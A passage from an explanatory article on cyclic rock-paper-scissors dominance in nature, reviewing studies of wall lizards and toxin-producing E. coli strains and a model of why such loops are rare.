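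Nobody has shown that the wall lizard's colours form a loop, so this case may not be the collapse of one, although it resembles a fourth gesture that beats rock, paper and scissors. Biologists often assumed a loop by analogy with the side-blotched lizard, and Abalos, Pérez i de Lanuza and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use*. They followed a wild population in the Pyrenees for five years and found that males of different colours did not differ in how faithful they were to a site, how much space they used or how many females they overlapped with. They then put equal numbers of each colour into ten enclosures, where colour made no difference to behaviour or reproductive success.

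Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that equal numbers are a poor test of whether a colour does better when rare, so rarity might still give some advantage. But wall lizards seem to lack the three ways of mating that make up the side-blotched lizard's loop. They are therefore evidence that a newcomer can end a long coexistence, but not that it can break a loop. The same gene, *SPR*, is behind the orange throats of both species, so similar colours, even when they come from the same gene, are not evidence that two species play the same game.

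### Bacteria that poison their rivals

Bacteria breed fast enough for researchers to follow them over many generations and measure each strain separately. The standard system uses three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One produces a colicin, a protein that kills other *E. coli*. A producing cell has to burst to release the toxin, and about 3% of them do. A second strain resists the toxin but does not make it, and a third is sensitive to it. Resistance slows growth a little, and making the toxin slows it more. Producers therefore kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow producers.

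In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested whether the loop keeps all three strains alive. They grew small colonies of each strain side by side on plates and regularly copied the whole pattern onto a fresh plate. All three strains survived. In shaken flasks, where the cells mixed freely, the toxin wiped out the sensitive strain and the resistant strain then outgrew the producer. The models predict this difference between local and well-mixed competition.

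Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley reported in 2004 that the game also takes place in the guts of living mice. The bacteria mix fairly well inside one gut but can pass between mice in the same cage, so a group of mice works somewhat like a set of patches.

Kerr's result depended on a particular arrangement on the plates, however. Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014), in *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, mixed the three strains, put a small drop on a plate and let the colony spread for 48 hours. They checked that the growth rates formed the loop, and counted a strain as a survivor if it still held part of the colony's edge. When the drop contained equal amounts of each strain, only the producer and the resistant strain survived.

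The toxin travels too far for the loop to protect the sensitive strain. In Weber and colleagues' model, which they had fitted to separate experiments, the toxin's effect extended about 125 micrometres, so sensitive cells almost everywhere in the mixed drop are within reach of a producer. All three strains did reach the edge when the producer started at a tenth of the others' amount, but simulations suggest that the sensitive strain would eventually have taken over. The simulations also suggest that, with equal starting amounts, the toxin's range would have to shrink to about 50 micrometres for the loop to protect the sensitive strain.

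In the simulations, all three strains could coexist for a while even without a loop, when the producer grew fastest and so beat both rivals. Finding all three strains together, as microbiologists often do in animal guts, is therefore weak evidence that a loop keeps them there.

### A loop without visible cycles

The most direct search for swings was a two-week experiment by Kuhn, Junier and colleagues (2023), reported in *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*. They grew the strains in one-millilitre 3D-printed containers, with fresh liquid flowing through and bacteria forming films on the walls. They used three nutrient mixtures and two flow speeds, with five containers for each combination, and measured each strain's share of the population once a day.

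They first checked the conditions for a loop. In all three mixtures the sensitive strain grew fastest and the producer slowest, and liquid from a producer culture killed more than 40% of sensitive cells within half an hour. These tests don't directly measure which strain wins each pairing. Producers grow more slowly than sensitive cells, and when rare they may release too little toxin to make up for it. The winner of that pairing would then depend on the starting shares, and the strains would not form a complete loop.

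No clear cycles appeared. With plenty of amino acids, which the cells need to make the toxin, producers held more than 80% of the population from the second day onwards. With few amino acids, they never exceeded 10%. In that case, the sensitive strain did best in a fast flow, which washed the toxin away, and the resistant strain did best in a slow one, where toxin lingered for days after most producers had gone. With an intermediate amount, containers under the same conditions developed differently, and what happened in the first few days often determined which strain led for the rest of the experiment.

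Cycles shorter than a day would have escaped daily sampling, and sampling the whole container could have hidden cycles in separate parts of the film. Kuhn and colleagues think the most likely reason they saw no cycles is that the toxin spread too easily. In their simulations on a grid, toxin that reaches every site at once kills sensitive cells everywhere, so the resistant strain gains as much from the cleared space as the producer does. Because the resistant strain also grows faster than the producer, it wins if there is enough toxin to eliminate the sensitive strain, and otherwise the sensitive strain wins. If toxin hardly spreads, producers cannot clear the space next to them. Lasting cycles appeared only when toxin spread an intermediate distance, so that most of the cells it killed were next to the producers' patches. Even then, producers had to release toxin, and the flow had to remove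 it, at moderate rates.

| Case | Did anyone measure the wins? | Do they close a loop? | Did the shares swing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-blotched lizards | Yes, through the effects of neighbours | In the 1996 data; in the 2017 payoffs only the best choice rotates | Yes, every four to five years |
| Common wall lizards | Tests found no differences in mating behaviour | Not shown | Two colours vanished after a new form arrived |
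| *E. coli*, plates and flasks | Yes | Yes | Coexistence on plates, loss of strains in flasks |
| *E. coli*, spreading colonies | Growth rates and killing | Yes | No, and the sensitive strain lost out from equal starts |
| *E. coli*, small containers | Growth rates and killing | Probably | No clear cycles in two weeks |

### How common are loops?

Biologists have reported a handful of other loops, including ones among marine animals that overgrow one another, grasses, and the sperm of competing male fruit flies. These reports don't show how common loops are, because people publish the loops they find. Testing every pair in a community gives a better estimate. *Why is cyclic dominance so rare?* (Park, Pichugin and Traulsen, 2020) cites a study of 20 strains of bacteria from a single grain of soil, in which only 3 of almost 1,000 triples formed a loop. Choosing the winner of each pair by coin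 flip would have produced about 250.

Kuhn and colleagues, by contrast, call loops rare in animals, more common in plants and widespread among microbes, since a loop can arise whenever a toxin kills some competitors but not others. The two views are compatible if loops are common among strains that make or resist a particular toxin but rare among strains that happen to live together. Part of the evidence for plants is inferred from how abundant species are at different sites, which is less direct than growing each pair together to see which wins.

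Park and colleagues asked how often evolution would produce a loop. In their model, individuals reproduce, sometimes with a mutation, and die faster when they earn low payoffs against those they meet. A mutant inherits its parent's payoffs with small random changes. In 5,000 simulated populations, after many mutations, 0.36% of triples of types were loops and 10.5% were rankings, in which one type beat both others and the second beat the third. Loops thus made up about 1 in 30 of the triples in which every pair had a winner, compared with the 1 in 4 expected if a coin flip decided each winner.

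Loops and rankings both lasted about five mutations on average. Loops were rare because they seldom formed, not because they disappeared sooner.

The first applies even to unrelated types with random payoffs. B can spread among A if B earns more against A than A earns against itself. A type's payoff against itself is equally likely to be the highest, the middle or the lowest of the three payoffs against it. In a loop, exactly one rival can spread among each type, so each type's own payoff must be in the middle, with the right rival above it. Each type meets this condition with probability 1/6, so the two possible directions of the loop have a combined probability of $2\times(\frac16)^3=\frac1{108}$. In a ranking, only the middle type must meet this condition. The top type needs its own payoff to be the highest and the bottom type needs its own to be the lowest, each with probability 1/3.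 The six possible rankings have a combined probability of $6\times\frac13\times\frac16\times\frac13=\frac19$. Loops are therefore 1 in 13 of the triples with three clear wins.

The second reason is that a mutant inherits payoffs close to its parent's. If A beats B, a mutant A′ of A will usually beat B as well, and the three form a ranking. A loop requires A′ to beat A but lose to B, which takes an unusually large change. When a third type arose by mutation from one of two unrelated ones, only about 2% of the triples in which every pair had a clear winner were loops. Loops were more common the longer the three lineages had evolved separately, but even the most favourable family tree produced them in only one in six triples.

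Park and colleagues conclude that loops should be more common between species that come together from elsewhere than within a species. The soil bacteria do not fit this well, because they formed only three loops in almost 1,000 triples, and unrelated types with random payoffs would give nine or so. Most of those strains probably beat one another in order of some shared trait, such as growth rate, which random payoffs leave out.

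The model also leaves out the tradeoff that seems to create the loop in *E. coli*, where immunity to a toxin slows growth. In the model, a type can improve against one rival without doing worse elsewhere. It also assumes a well-mixed population, and Park and colleagues note that loops might form more often if individuals interacted only with their neighbours. Their results are therefore a reason to expect few loops by chance, but not an estimate of how many exist in nature.

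A loop can also fail to form if its types arise one at a time. If paper arises in a population of rock, it takes over unless scissors appear before rock is gone, which requires frequent mutation or a large population. Corl and colleagues point out that the lizards may have avoided this problem. If a single mutation in an orange population produced males that guard mates when they have a territory and sneak when they do not, it would have added both missing behaviours at once. Many other species have three kinds of male, at least one of which depends partly on circumstances, so they expect more loops of this type to be found.
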